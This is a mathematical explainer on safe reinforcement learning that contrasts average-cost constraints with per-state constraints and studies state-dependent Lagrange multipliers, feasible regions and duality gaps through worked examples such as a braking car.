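# State-dependent Lagrange multipliers in safe reinforcement learning

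## Constrained reinforcement learning and what an average constraint permits

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping some measure of harm below a limit. It is usually applied to robots, vehicles and other machines for which one bad mistake outweighs a high reward. Most methods set the limit on average harm and enforce it with a single adjustable penalty weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. Because the average can stay below the limit even when harm in some states exceeds it, a smaller body of work gives each state its own multiplier, usually with a neural network, so that the limit holds in every state.

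### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent in state $s_t$ picks an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r_t$ and moves to a next state, which depends, perhaps with some randomness, only on the current state and action. This set-up is called a Markov decision process, and a rule $\pi$ for choosing actions from states is called a policy. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a car approaching a stationary obstacle. The state is the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle, the action is how hard it brakes, and the reward is minus the square of the deceleration, so gentler braking earns a higher reward.

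Rewards arrive over time and the learner needs a way to add them up. The value function

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big]$$

is the expected sum of rewards from state $s$ onward under policy $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number a little below 1, shrinks later rewards: at $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now. A close relative, the Q-function, gives the value of taking a particular action first and following the policy afterwards. Both obey a Bellman equation, which Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, set out in the form

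$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi}(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The equation is useful because it ties the long run to a single step, and a learner can correct its estimates after every move without waiting for the episode to end.

Actor-critic methods train two neural networks together. The critic estimates the Q-function, and the actor is the policy, which is trained to favor actions with high estimated Q-values. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) points out that the actor also affects the critic, because it determines which data the critic learns from. Many versions store past transitions in a large replay buffer and sample random batches from it, so that each transition can be used in many updates.

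Soft actor-critic is an algorithm of this kind that encourages exploration by adding a bonus for randomness in the actor's choices. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) both build their methods for statewise safety on it.

### A limit on cost and a price for breaking it

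On reward alone, the car in the example would never brake. Any deceleration lowers its score and hitting the obstacle does not. A designer could subtract a penalty for crashing, but would then have to guess how large to make it. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps harm in separate accounts. It adds a second signal, the cost $c_t$, and a limit $d$ on its expected discounted sum:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma_c^{t}c_t\Big]\le d.$$

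The cost has its own discount factor $\gamma_c$, often equal to $\gamma$. Both expectations average over the start states and everything that happens afterwards. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take the formalism from Eitan Altman's 1999 book and list the expected cumulative constraint among the most popular of the seven formulations they compare.

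The standard way to solve a CMDP is to fold the constraint into the objective with a scalar multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=-J(\pi)+\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-d\big).$$

The policy minimises this Lagrangian and the multiplier maximises it. For a fixed $\lambda$ the policy's half of the job is ordinary reinforcement learning. Costs add up over time exactly as rewards do, so minimising $L$ amounts to maximising the value of a modified reward, $r-\lambda c$. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) uses this same reduction. It means that any algorithm for the unconstrained problem will serve for the constrained one. The multiplier's half is dual ascent, a small step in the direction of the violation, cut off at zero:

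$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(C(\pi)-d)\},$$

with step size $\alpha$. (Some authors write the Lagrangian with the opposite sign, and then the same step goes by the name of dual descent.) If the policy runs over the limit at the current price, the price is too low, and the update raises it until harm stops paying. If the policy has cost to spare, the price is too high and the policy is giving up reward for nothing, so the update lowers it.

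A toy problem shows how the multiplier moves. Suppose a machine chooses a speed $x$, receives a reward of $10x-x^2/2$ and incurs a cost of $x$, which is limited to 6. With a multiplier of $\lambda$, its best speed is $10-\lambda$. If $\lambda$ starts at 0 and the step size is 0.5, the machine first chooses speed 10, which is 4 over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises to 2. The next speed is 8, which is 2 over, so $\lambda$ rises to 3. It then rises to 3.5 and continues toward 4, where the best speed is exactly 6. If $\lambda$ starts at 6, it falls toward 4. With a limit of 12, the constraint would not bind, and $\lambda$ would settle at zero.

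For any policy within the limit, the largest value of $L$ over all $\lambda\ge0$ is $-J(\pi)$. For any policy over the limit, $L$ grows without bound as $\lambda$ grows. Finding the policy that minimises this maximum therefore solves the constrained problem exactly. Algorithms reverse the order by fixing a multiplier first and then looking for a policy, so they rely on strong duality, which guarantees that both orders have the same optimal value. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) establishes strong duality for learners that see only part of the state, with an explicit upper bound on the optimal multiplier. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* credits the result for CMDPs to 2019 work by Paternain and others. However, strong duality concerns optimal values and does not by itself ensure that the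 policy at the end of training obeys the limit.

### Two starts and one average

The constraint limits the average cost over start states, so a policy can satisfy it while exceeding the limit from some of them. Suppose a task has two equally likely start states and a limit of 10, and the policy incurs a cost of 0 from the first state and 20 from the second. The average is 10, so the constraint holds, the dual ascent step is zero, and the multiplier does not change. Yet every episode that begins in the second state incurs twice the limit.

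In their experiments, Ma and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to each dangerous step and use a discount factor of 0.99, so danger in 10 per cent of steps gives a discounted cost of about $0.1/(1-0.99)=10$, and danger in 20 per cent gives about 20.

The lopsided policy can be optimal under the average constraint. Suppose that incurring cost earns no reward from the first start but one unit of reward per unit of cost from the second. The best policy under the average limit then has costs of 0 and 20, for an average reward of 10. Limiting each start to a cost of 10 would halve that reward. With a single multiplier for the whole problem, the optimiser incurs all the permitted cost wherever it earns the most reward. A separate multiplier for each state, $\lambda(s)$, could penalise cost more at the second start without changing the penalty at the first.

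The CMDP averages over start states, the time steps within an episode, and chance. Ma and colleagues object mainly to the average over start states. They add that constraints on the worst few per cent of outcomes do not solve this, because those constraints still pool all the start states. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) objects to the average over time. A car must keep a safe distance from traffic at every moment, because it can collide in a single step even if its average distance is large.

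Trained systems can also meet a limit on average while breaking it in many individual episodes. Ma and colleagues tested algorithms with a scalar multiplier in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent collects bonuses among obstacles. The limit allowed danger in 10 per cent of steps. On a driving task, PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used method, averaged 9.8 per cent over five training runs, but 47 of 100 test episodes with the final networks exceeded the limit.

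A single episode can exceed the limit by bad luck even from a start that is safe on average, so the count of 47 somewhat overstates the number of unsafe starts. For a similar method on another task, Ma and colleagues plotted the estimated future cost of a batch of states, which is a more direct measure. The distribution was roughly symmetric and peaked near the limit, so about half the states were above it. This is expected when a learner is trained to raise reward until its average cost reaches the limit.

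The same problem occurs in language models. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call it "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. The prompt corresponds to the start state, and a learned model assigns each response a cost, which is positive if the response is unsafe. In their example, the responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The mean cost of −2.5 is under a limit of zero, but the second response is still unsafe. Negative costs make the problem worse because one very cautious response can offset a harmful one.

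They also fine-tuned a model that already met the limit on average, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make the model safer, because the constraint was already satisfied.

If the cost from every start is at most $d$, then so is the average, so a policy that is safe from each start also satisfies the CMDP's constraint. The converse is false, as the example with two starts shows. Requiring safety from every start leaves fewer policies to choose from, so the best attainable reward is either equal or lower.

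### What a statewise constraint can limit

A statewise constraint is a limit that must hold separately for each state. Researchers use the term for limits on three different quantities.

One is the immediate cost. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define a statewise version of the CMDP in which the cost of every single transition must stay below a threshold. A robot holding a glass, for instance, may let go only above a stable surface. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) treats a softer variant that bounds the expected cost at each step. The second quantity is the cost value function,

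$$v_C^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma_c^{t}c_t\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],$$

the CMDP's own sum without the averaging over starts. The third is the worst violation anywhere on the future trajectory, which reachability theory calls the safety value function.

One short drive tells the three apart. A car must stay at least 5 m behind a van. Its gap over successive steps is 8, 6, 3 and then 9 m for good. Write $h$ for the shortfall, the required gap minus the actual one, and charge a cost of 1 whenever $h$ is positive. Judged from the first state, with a discount factor of 0.99:

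| Quantity limited | Value at the first state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate shortfall, $h(s_0)$ | −3 m | passes |
| Cost value function | $0.99^2\approx0.98$ | passes a limit of 10, fails a limit of 0 |
| Worst future shortfall, $\max_t h(s_t)$ | 2 m | fails |

A limit on the immediate cost would rule this drive out if it held at every step forever. But a learner that checks only the present step gets no warning until the gap has already closed. Yang and colleagues show this problem in controllers that plan a few 0.1-second steps ahead, require no collision within that window, and then plan again. When the window was short, some cars crashed from positions in which they could have stopped. Longer windows made more starting positions safe.

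The cost value function looks ahead, but how strict a bound on it is depends on the limit $d$. With costs of 0 and 1 and a limit of zero, the bound holds at a state exactly when the policy never violates the constraint from that state onward. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states this equivalence as a proposition. Any positive limit permits some violation, and discounting shrinks the contribution of distant violations, so one that occurs 500 steps away adds less than 0.01 to the cost value.

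The sum has an advantage over the worst case because it reflects how often violations occur. But the worst case depends on how close a trajectory came to the constraint boundary, whereas a cost of 0 or 1 is the same for a narrow miss and a wide one.

Even under a statewise limit, some trajectories may exceed the limit by chance, because the cost value function is still an expectation over the randomness that follows the starting state. Wachi and colleagues therefore distinguish constraints that hold on average from constraints that hold with probability one. Zhao and colleagues also distinguish safety throughout training from safety after convergence, and they place Lagrangian methods in the second group. With these methods, the learner may crash many times before the multiplier settles.

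### Doomed but not yet crashed

No policy can satisfy a sensible statewise constraint from every state. Suppose the braking car can decelerate at no more than 5 m/s², the figure that Ma and colleagues use. A car at speed $v$ with constant deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop, which is 10 m from 10 m/s and 14.4 m from 12 m/s. If the car is 12 m from the obstacle and approaching it at 12 m/s, its current state violates no constraint, but even with the brakes fully on from that instant, it will hit the obstacle about 1.4 seconds later at nearly 5 m/s.

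A state is feasible if at least one policy starting from it satisfies the constraint. For the car, these are the states with $v^2\le 2ad$, where $d$ is now the distance to the obstacle. Yu and colleagues use "safe" in a weaker sense. A safe state satisfies the constraint now, but from some safe states every policy leads to a violation.

A policy's feasible region is the set of states from which that policy always satisfies the constraint. A timid driver who never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s² needs 20 m to stop from 10 m/s. If the obstacle is 15 m away, the state is outside this driver's region, but it is still feasible because harder braking can stop the car in time. The largest feasible region contains every state that some policy can keep safe, so it includes every policy's own region. Here, braking at full force from the start attains the largest region but scores poorly because the reward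 favours gentle stops. A steady 1 m/s² is enough from 10 m/s when the obstacle is 50 m away, so the desired policy brakes hard only near the boundary of the largest region.

The feasible region also depends on the machine and on the form of the constraint. Yang and colleagues give their car brakes that decelerate it at 10 m/s², which halves every stopping distance and so enlarges the region. Ma and colleagues define feasibility by whether the cost value function stays within its limit, while Yu and colleagues require that no violation ever occur. The two definitions agree when costs are 0 or 1 and the limit is zero. If the limit were 10, every state of the braking problem would count as feasible under Ma and colleagues' definition, because a crash that ends the episode adds at most 1 to the cost value.

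These definitions allow a statewise constraint that a policy can meet. Ma and colleagues require $v_C^{\pi}(s)\le d$ from every feasible start state and leave the other states unconstrained. They also tested an average constraint on the braking task. They drew start states evenly from the true feasible region, so that safety was possible from all of them, and trained a simple policy with a scalar multiplier. They then ran the car from 10,000 combinations of distance and speed and recorded the collisions. The states that the trained policy kept safe matched the true feasible region poorly. Part of the mismatch may come from the basic training method rather than the constraint, since the experiment did not separate the two.

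School mechanics gives a one-line formula for the boundary of the feasible region for a car on a straight road, but nobody has such a formula for a robot among moving obstacles. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies finding the largest feasible region as the main challenge in solving problems of this kind. The learner starts with a set of possible start states and no information about which of them make it impossible to satisfy the constraint.

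## Lagrange multipliers as functions of the state

Lagrange's method attaches a multiplier to every constraint, so if each start state has its own limit, each also has its own multiplier. Ten start states give ten multipliers. If the start states fill a continuous region, such as all combinations of speed and distance for the braking car, there are infinitely many constraints, and their multipliers form a function of the state.

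### The statewise Lagrangian

Let $p_0(s)$ be the probability (or probability density) that an episode starts in state $s$, and let $S_F$ be the set of feasible start states. The policy must satisfy $v_C^{\pi}(s)\le d$ for every $s$ in $S_F$. Ma and colleagues form the Lagrangian by adding up the priced violations:

$$L(\pi,\eta)=-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_0}\big[v^{\pi}(s)\big]+\sum_{s\in S_F}\eta(s)\,\big(v_C^{\pi}(s)-d\big),\qquad \eta(s)\ge 0.$$

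The policy minimises $L$ and the multipliers maximise it. A pair $(\pi^*,\eta^*)$ is a solution of this two-sided problem when four conditions hold:

1. $\pi^*$ minimises $L(\pi,\eta^*)$ over all policies.
2. $v_C^{\pi^*}(s)\le d$ in every feasible start state.
3. $\eta^*(s)\ge 0$ everywhere.
4. $\eta^*(s)\,\big(v_C^{\pi^*}(s)-d\big)=0$ in every feasible start state.

The fourth condition is complementary slackness. In states where the policy's cost is below the limit, the bracket is negative and any positive multiplier would lower $L$, so the maximising multiplier is zero. A positive multiplier therefore means that the policy's cost is at the limit in that state. Ma and colleagues write the condition as a strict either/or, with a zero multiplier where there is slack and a positive one where there is none, but the multiplier and the slack can also both be zero.

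Any pair that meets the four conditions solves the constrained problem. Take some other policy $\pi$ that is safe from every feasible start. Then

$$-J(\pi^*)=L(\pi^*,\eta^*)\le L(\pi,\eta^*)\le -J(\pi).$$

The equality is complementary slackness, the first inequality is condition 1, and the second holds because a safe policy's violations, weighted by the multipliers, are all zero or negative. So $\pi$ earns no more than $\pi^*$. The argument needs no convexity, but it assumes that such a pair exists, which is far from guaranteed when there are infinitely many constraints.

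### From a sum over states to a sampled average

A learning algorithm cannot compute the sum in $L$. It does not know which states are feasible, and in a continuous space it could not visit them all anyway. Ma and colleagues get round this by weighting each constraint by the start distribution. Substituting $\eta(s)=p_0(s)\lambda(s)$ gives

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_0}\Big[-v^{\pi}(s)+\lambda(s)\,\big(v_C^{\pi}(s)-d\big)\Big],$$

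which an algorithm can estimate by drawing start states and averaging. Wherever $p_0(s)$ is positive, $p_0(s)(v_C^{\pi}(s)-d)\le 0$ and $v_C^{\pi}(s)-d\le 0$ are the same requirement, so the set of permitted policies does not change. Only the scale of the multiplier does: $\lambda(s)=\eta(s)/p_0(s)$. For a given $\eta$, a start state that comes up half as often has twice the $\lambda$.

Where $p_0(s)=0$, the weighted constraint becomes $0\le 0$, which every policy satisfies. If the training starts never include a fast approach at short range, for example, no term in the Lagrangian penalises a policy that crashes from there. For their reachability constraint, Yu and colleagues prove that if the start states include the whole of the largest feasible region, every policy that satisfies the constraint keeps that whole region safe. In a continuous space, where any single state has probability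 zero, the expectation enforces the limit at almost every state, and at every state in the support of $p_0$ if the cost value varies continuously.

The weighting also affects learning speed. The derivative of $L$ with respect to $\lambda(s)$ is $p_0(s)(v_C^{\pi}(s)-d)$, so if we store a separate multiplier for each state, the multiplier for a state where episodes rarely start grows slowly even when the violation there is large.

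In practice, Ma and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all draw states from a replay buffer, which holds states from the middle of episodes as well as their starts. This makes the constraint stricter when the limit is positive. Suppose the limit is 10, an episode's starting state has a cost value of 10, and the first 100 steps incur no cost. With a discount factor of 0.99, the cost value after those steps is $10/0.99^{100}\approx 27$. The starting state satisfies the limit, but a learner that applies the same limit to every state in the buffer will penalise the later state.

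### A worked example

Let $s$ be uniform on the interval from 1 to 5. The agent sees $s$, picks a number $a$, and the episode ends. The reward is $-\tfrac12(a-s)^2$, which is highest when $a$ equals $s$. The cost is $a$, with a limit of 3.

Under the average constraint, the agent can choose $a=s$, which gives a reward of 0, the best possible. The mean of $s$ is 3, so the average cost equals the limit and the multiplier is 0. However, the action exceeds 3 in every state above 3, which is half of them.

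Under the statewise constraint, the Lagrangian separates into one small problem per state: minimise

$$\tfrac12(a-s)^2+\lambda(s)(a-3).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $a=s-\lambda(s)$. If $s<3$, the choice $a=s$ leaves slack, so complementary slackness gives $\lambda(s)=0$. If $s>3$, the constraint binds, so $a=3$ and $\lambda(s)=s-3$. At $s=3$ the slack and the multiplier are both zero, which is the borderline case. Altogether,

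$$a(s)=\min(s,3),\qquad \lambda(s)=\max(s-3,0),$$

and the average reward is

$$-\int_3^5 \tfrac12(s-3)^2\,\tfrac14\,ds=-\tfrac13.$$

In the unweighted Lagrangian the multiplier would be $\eta(s)=\lambda(s)/4$, because the density of the start distribution is $\tfrac14$. The actions would be identical.

A constant multiplier could also force the action down, but it does so clumsily:

| Multiplier | Action | Average reward | Share of states over the limit |
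|---|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | $s$ | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 everywhere | $s-1$ | −1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 everywhere | $s-2$ | −2 | none |
| $\max(s-3,0)$ | $\min(s,3)$ | −1/3 | none |

A constant multiplier of 1 is too high for the states below 3, where it lowers harmless actions, and too low for those above 4. Zhang and colleagues describe the same pattern in trained systems, whose policies are overly cautious in safe regions and unsafe in hazardous ones. A constant multiplier of 2 makes every state safe but reduces reward by six times as much as the multiplier function does.

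The multiplier also measures how fast the best reward rises as the limit is loosened. If the limit rises from 3 to $3+\varepsilon$, the best statewise reward becomes $-(2-\varepsilon)^3/24$, which grows at a rate of $\tfrac12$ when $\varepsilon$ is near zero. This rate equals the average of $\lambda(s)$ over the start states. Loosening the limit raises the reward most at $s=5$ and not at all for $s<3$.

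### Why statewise safety cannot raise the optimal reward

Whenever every start state is feasible, the best return under the statewise constraint is at most the best return under the average constraint, as with −1/3 and 0 here. A policy that is safe from each start state also meets the average constraint, so the policies allowed by the statewise constraint are a subset of those allowed by the average constraint.

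The same order also follows from the multipliers. If $\lambda(s)$ is constant, the weighted Lagrangian becomes the ordinary Lagrangian of the CMDP, because $\mathbb{E}[\lambda(v_C^{\pi}(s)-d)]=\lambda(C(\pi)-d)$. Maximising over all non-negative functions therefore gives at least as large a value as maximising over non-negative scalars, and since $L$ contains the reward with a minus sign, a larger value means less reward. Ma and colleagues state a theorem with the order reversed, but the example shows that this cannot be right in general.

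The assumption about feasible starts matters. Suppose there are two equally likely starts and the cost limit is 10. The agent earns one unit of reward per unit of cost from the first start, and incurs a cost of 16 from the second whatever it does. The average constraint counts the 16, which leaves room for a cost of only 4 from the first start. The statewise constraint drops the second start because it can't meet the limit, and permits a cost of 10 from the first. The statewise problem earns more here, but only because it ignores the unavoidable cost from the second start.

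### When the multiplier is not a function

In the example on $[1,5]$ every state has its own action, so the agent can fix a violation in one state without touching the others. Now let a single action $a$ serve all states. The task is to minimise $\tfrac12(a-5)^2$ subject to

$$a\le 2+(s-3)^2\quad\text{for every } s \text{ in } [1,5].$$

The constraint is tightest at $s=3$, where it requires $a\le 2$, so the solution is $a=2$. Complementary slackness allows a positive multiplier only where the constraint holds with equality, so $\lambda(s)$ must be zero everywhere except at $s=3$. But at $a=2$, the derivative condition $(a-5)+\int\lambda(s)\,ds=0$ requires $\int\lambda(s)\,ds=3$. No ordinary function satisfies both conditions, because a function that is zero everywhere except at one point has an integral of zero.

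A measure works as the multiplier because it assigns mass to sets of states and can put positive mass on a single point. Here the multiplier is a point mass of 3 at $s=3$. As a density, it is infinite there, even though $s=3$ is feasible.

The problem shows up in dual ascent. If $\lambda(s)$ starts at 0 and the action adjusts after each small step to its best value, $5-\int\lambda(s)\,ds$, the multiplier grows into a hump around $s=3$ that becomes taller and narrower as its area approaches 3. Solving for the hump's shape shows that its height grows as the cube root of the number of steps. With a step size of 0.1, the peak is about 17 after 10,000 steps and about 170 after 10 million. The multiplier at $s=3$ therefore never converges, but the policy does, and its action is already within 0.01 of the right answer after 10,000 steps.

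The difficulty is still present on a finite grid, but it is harder to see. If 40 equally likely states include $s=3$, then $\eta(3)=3$, an unremarkable number. But the sampled form divides this by the state's probability, $1/40$, so $\lambda(3)=120$. With 400 equally likely states, $\lambda(3)=1{,}200$. Yu and colleagues prove convergence for finite state spaces, where every such multiplier is a finite number.

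The same problem can also arise without a shared action, in real controllers that can act differently at every moment. Suppose a cart leaves position 0 at speed 1 and must return one second later at speed 1 in the opposite direction, with as little effort as possible, where effort is half the integral of squared acceleration. Without a wall, it would use a constant acceleration of −2 and travel out to 0.25. With a wall at 0.2, the best path touches the wall at a single instant, halfway through, and the multiplier is a point mass of 9.6 at that instant. Moving the wall outward would reduce effort at a rate of 9.6 per unit of distance. Although the cart can choose its acceleration freely at each moment, its position depends on all its earlier accelerations.

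Control theorists have long known that multipliers for pointwise state constraints are "measures rather than functions", as *Lipschitz continuity of solutions and corresponding multipliers* (2021) puts it. This is because a multiplier is a linear rule that turns a whole pattern of violations into one number, and when the violations vary continuously, a theorem of Riesz identifies all such rules with measures. *First and second order optimality conditions for optimal control problems* (2012) defines its multipliers this way, and *Geometric and numerical methods for a state constrained minimum time control problem* (2019) applies the theorem to an electric vehicle with limits on its current and speed.

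*Exact Penalty Functions for Optimal Control Problems II* (2019) explains why an optimal multiplier may not exist among ordinary functions. The usual existence proof separates two convex sets with a plane, which requires the set of permitted constraint values to have an interior. The set has an interior if the distance between two functions is their largest difference, because a constraint value of −1 everywhere stays negative under any change smaller than 1. It has no interior in the space $L^2$ of square-integrable functions, where distance is an average. Raising the same function by 2 on an interval of width 0.0001 is a change of only 0.02 in $L^2$, but it violates the constraint. Zhang and colleagues place their multipliers in $L^2$ for their convergence proof, arguing that a network on a bounded region has bounded outputs. But in the shared-action problem, no square-integrable multiplier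 is optimal even though the multiplier is bounded at every step of dual ascent.

Multipliers can be well behaved for mixed constraints, which involve the control directly at the same point, as $a(s)\le 3$ does. For such constraints in systems governed by partial differential equations, *Lipschitz continuity of solutions and corresponding multipliers* proves that, under suitable assumptions, the multipliers are functions with bounded slope. *Regularity of multipliers and second-order optimality conditions for semilinear parabolic optimal control* (2023) gives surjectivity of the linearised constraints as a condition for multipliers to be ordinary functions. Surjectivity means that small changes in the control can produce any small pattern of changes in the constraint values. In the example on $[1,5]$, changing $a(s)$ moves only the constraint at $s$, so any pattern is possible, and the multiplier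 $\max(s-3,0)$ has a slope of at most 1. The shared action fails this condition because it can only shift all the constraints together.

Statewise constraints in reinforcement learning are mostly difficult to handle because they are coupled. The cost value of a state depends on the actions taken at all later states, and trajectories from many starting states may pass through the same bottleneck. A policy network adds further coupling, since each weight affects the action in many states.

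### A network with finitely many weights

Semi-infinite programming is optimisation with finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints, which describes the training of a policy network rather well. *Semi-infinite programming, duality, discretization and optimality conditions* (Shapiro, 2008) surveys the theory. If the problem is convex, the constraints vary continuously over a closed and bounded set of states, and some choice of variables satisfies all of them strictly, then some optimal multiplier consists of at most $n$ point masses, where $n$ is the number of variables. The shared-action problem has one variable and one point mass. Shapiro gives a similar result for local optima of smooth problems that need not be convex, provided that some small change in the variables would relax all the binding constraints at once.

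So for a network with a million weights, at most a million states need a positive multiplier under these conditions. Other valid multipliers can still be ordinary functions, and there are often many. If the policy in the example on $[1,5]$ is instead $a(s)=\min(s,\theta)$, with a single adjustable number $\theta$, the best safe value is $\theta=3$. The derivative condition then fixes only the total mass of the multiplier on the states above 3, which must be $\tfrac12$. The density $(s-3)/4$ has that total, as does a point mass of $\tfrac12$ at $s=4$ or at $s=5$, and all of these support the same optimal policy.

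This complicates interpreting a trained multiplier state by state. Shapiro's condition for a unique multiplier requires, among other things, that the binding constraints have linearly independent gradients. In this example, every binding constraint has the same gradient with respect to $\theta$. In a policy network, the constraints at neighbouring states will often have almost the same gradient, so their individual multipliers may be poorly determined even when the sum is well determined.

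### Conditions for a multiplier to exist

Slater's condition, also called strict feasibility, requires that some policy satisfy every constraint with room to spare. For convex problems with continuous constraints on a closed and bounded set, Shapiro reports that the set of optimal multipliers is non-empty and bounded if and only if Slater's condition holds. *A Lagrange Multiplier Method for Semilinear Elliptic State Constrained Optimal Control Problems* (2018) uses a linearised version for non-convex control problems, which requires that some change of the control bring the state, to first order, below its bound by a fixed margin at every point. The paper notes that multipliers may not exist without a condition of this kind.

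Suppose the braking car commits to one constant deceleration $a$ of at most 5 m/s² and minimises $a^2$. From 10 m/s it needs $50/a$ metres to stop. With 12 m available, it brakes at about 4.2 m/s² and the multiplier is $a^3/25\approx2.9$. With exactly 10 m available, the car is at the edge of the feasible set: it must brake at 5 m/s², and no allowed deceleration stops it sooner. Every multiplier from 5 upward is then optimal, so the set of optimal multipliers is unbounded. If dual ascent overshoots to 50, it cannot bring the multiplier back down, because the violation can be zero but never negative.

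States like this lie on the boundary of the largest feasible region. Yu and colleagues recommend a start distribution that covers the whole region, including these states, so not every start state is strictly feasible. They list an assumption called strict feasibility, but they write it with $\le$ instead of $<$, so it requires only ordinary feasibility.

A limit of zero on accumulated cost causes the same problem in every state. Costs of 0 and 1 cannot add up to less than zero, so no policy satisfies $v_C^{\pi}(s)\le 0$ strictly. Zhang and colleagues use this constraint in their practical algorithm. With exact cost values, plain dual ascent could raise a multiplier or leave it unchanged, but never lower it.

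Whether a finite multiplier exists then depends on how sharply the cost rises at the boundary. Suppose an agent minimises $\tfrac12(a-5)^2$ subject to $a \le 3$. The cost can be either $\max(a-3,0)$ or its square; both forbid the same actions, and the state is feasible under both. With the first cost, any multiplier of 2 or more gives $a=3$. With the squared cost, a multiplier of $\lambda$ gives $a=3+2/(1+2\lambda)$, which is 3.67 at $\lambda=1$ and 3.01 at $\lambda=100$, and no finite multiplier gives exactly 3.

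Even when strict feasibility holds, the multiplier may belong to a limiting constraint that is not among those imposed. If the action is still shared but its limit applies only at the states $3+1/k$ for $k=1,2,3,\dots$, the constraints are $a\le 2+1/k^2$, which together still force $a\le2$. None of them binds at $a=2$, so complementary slackness sets every multiplier to zero, although the total must be 3. *Strong duality in infinite convex optimization* (2025) handles such problems by adding a multiplier for a limiting constraint, $\lambda_\infty$, which equals 3 here. Placing a multiplier of 3 at a single state and increasing $k$ brings the dual value arbitrarily close to the optimum, so there is no duality gap, but no choice of ordinary multipliers attains the optimum.

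### Duality gaps

Dual ascent relies on strong duality, which holds for ordinary CMDPs. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves this with occupation measures, which record the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state and action. Reward and cost are linear in the occupation measure. The possible occupation measures form a convex set, because the average of two policies' measures is the measure of some third policy. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the cost limit, and *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) explains how this concavity and Slater's condition together make the duality gap zero.

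The argument fails for statewise constraints, since each start state has its own occupation measure and a single policy must produce all of them. A small example shows that a duality gap is possible. Let an agent start in $x$ or $y$ with equal probability, with a limit of 1 on expected cost from each. At $x$ it can take a shortcut (reward 4, cost 2) that ends the episode, or move to $y$ with no reward or cost. At $y$ it can take a risk (reward 1, cost 1) or stop with no reward or cost. If the agent acts only on its current state, its best safe policy takes the shortcut with probability 0.29 and the risk with probability 0.59, for an average reward of 1.09. The lowest upper bound that any pair of multipliers gives is 1.25. The gap exists even though Slater's condition holds, since an agent that always moves to $y$ and stops there incurs no cost.

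The best action at $y$ depends on where the agent started. An agent that started at $y$ can take the risk within its allowance, while one that arrived from $x$ would do better to save its allowance for the shortcut. An agent that remembers where it started can do both and earn 1.5, with no duality gap. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) shows a related conflict in a two-state CMDP where the best memoryless policy changes with the start distribution. Without constraints, a single policy is optimal from every start.

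In *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026) avoid the conflict by posing a separate problem for each start state and letting the policy depend on the history since the start. Their constraint limits the probability of ever leaving a safe set. They extend the state with a flag that records whether the system has left the set, and assign a cost of 1 to the first exit only. The expected total cost then equals the probability of an exit, which turns the problem into a CMDP, and they prove strong duality for it. Each start state has its own scalar multiplier, and the multiplier function maps each start state to its multiplier.

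Limits on the worst violation are harder still, because a maximum is not a sum. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a gap can exist for the kind of constraint that Yu and colleagues use, even under Slater's condition. In their example an agent can stop, for a reward of 4 and no cost, or continue, for a reward of 8 and a cost of ½, and then choose again. The discount factor is 0.9 and the expected peak cost must not exceed 0.4. An agent that stops with probability $p$ at each step has an expected peak of $(1-p)/2$, so $p$ must be at least 0.2, and the best reward is 25.7. The dual bound is 64.8. (The printed proof has a sign error in the Lagrangian. With the sign corrected, the optimal multiplier is 152 and both values stand.)

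Memory closes this gap too. Once the agent has continued, its peak cost is already ½, and continuing again does not raise it. An agent that stops at the first step with probability 0.2 and otherwise continues forever has an expected peak of 0.4 and a reward of $0.2\times4+0.8\times80=64.8$, which equals the dual bound. The agent needs only the kind of flag that Cordiano and colleagues add.

With a multiplier of 152, though, always stopping and always continuing tie for the best Lagrangian value. Always stopping gives up most of the reward and always continuing exceeds the limit, so knowing the right multiplier is not enough to determine what the agent should do. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) finds a similar problem in ordinary CMDPs, where the duality gap is zero, and does not attribute it to a lack of convexity.

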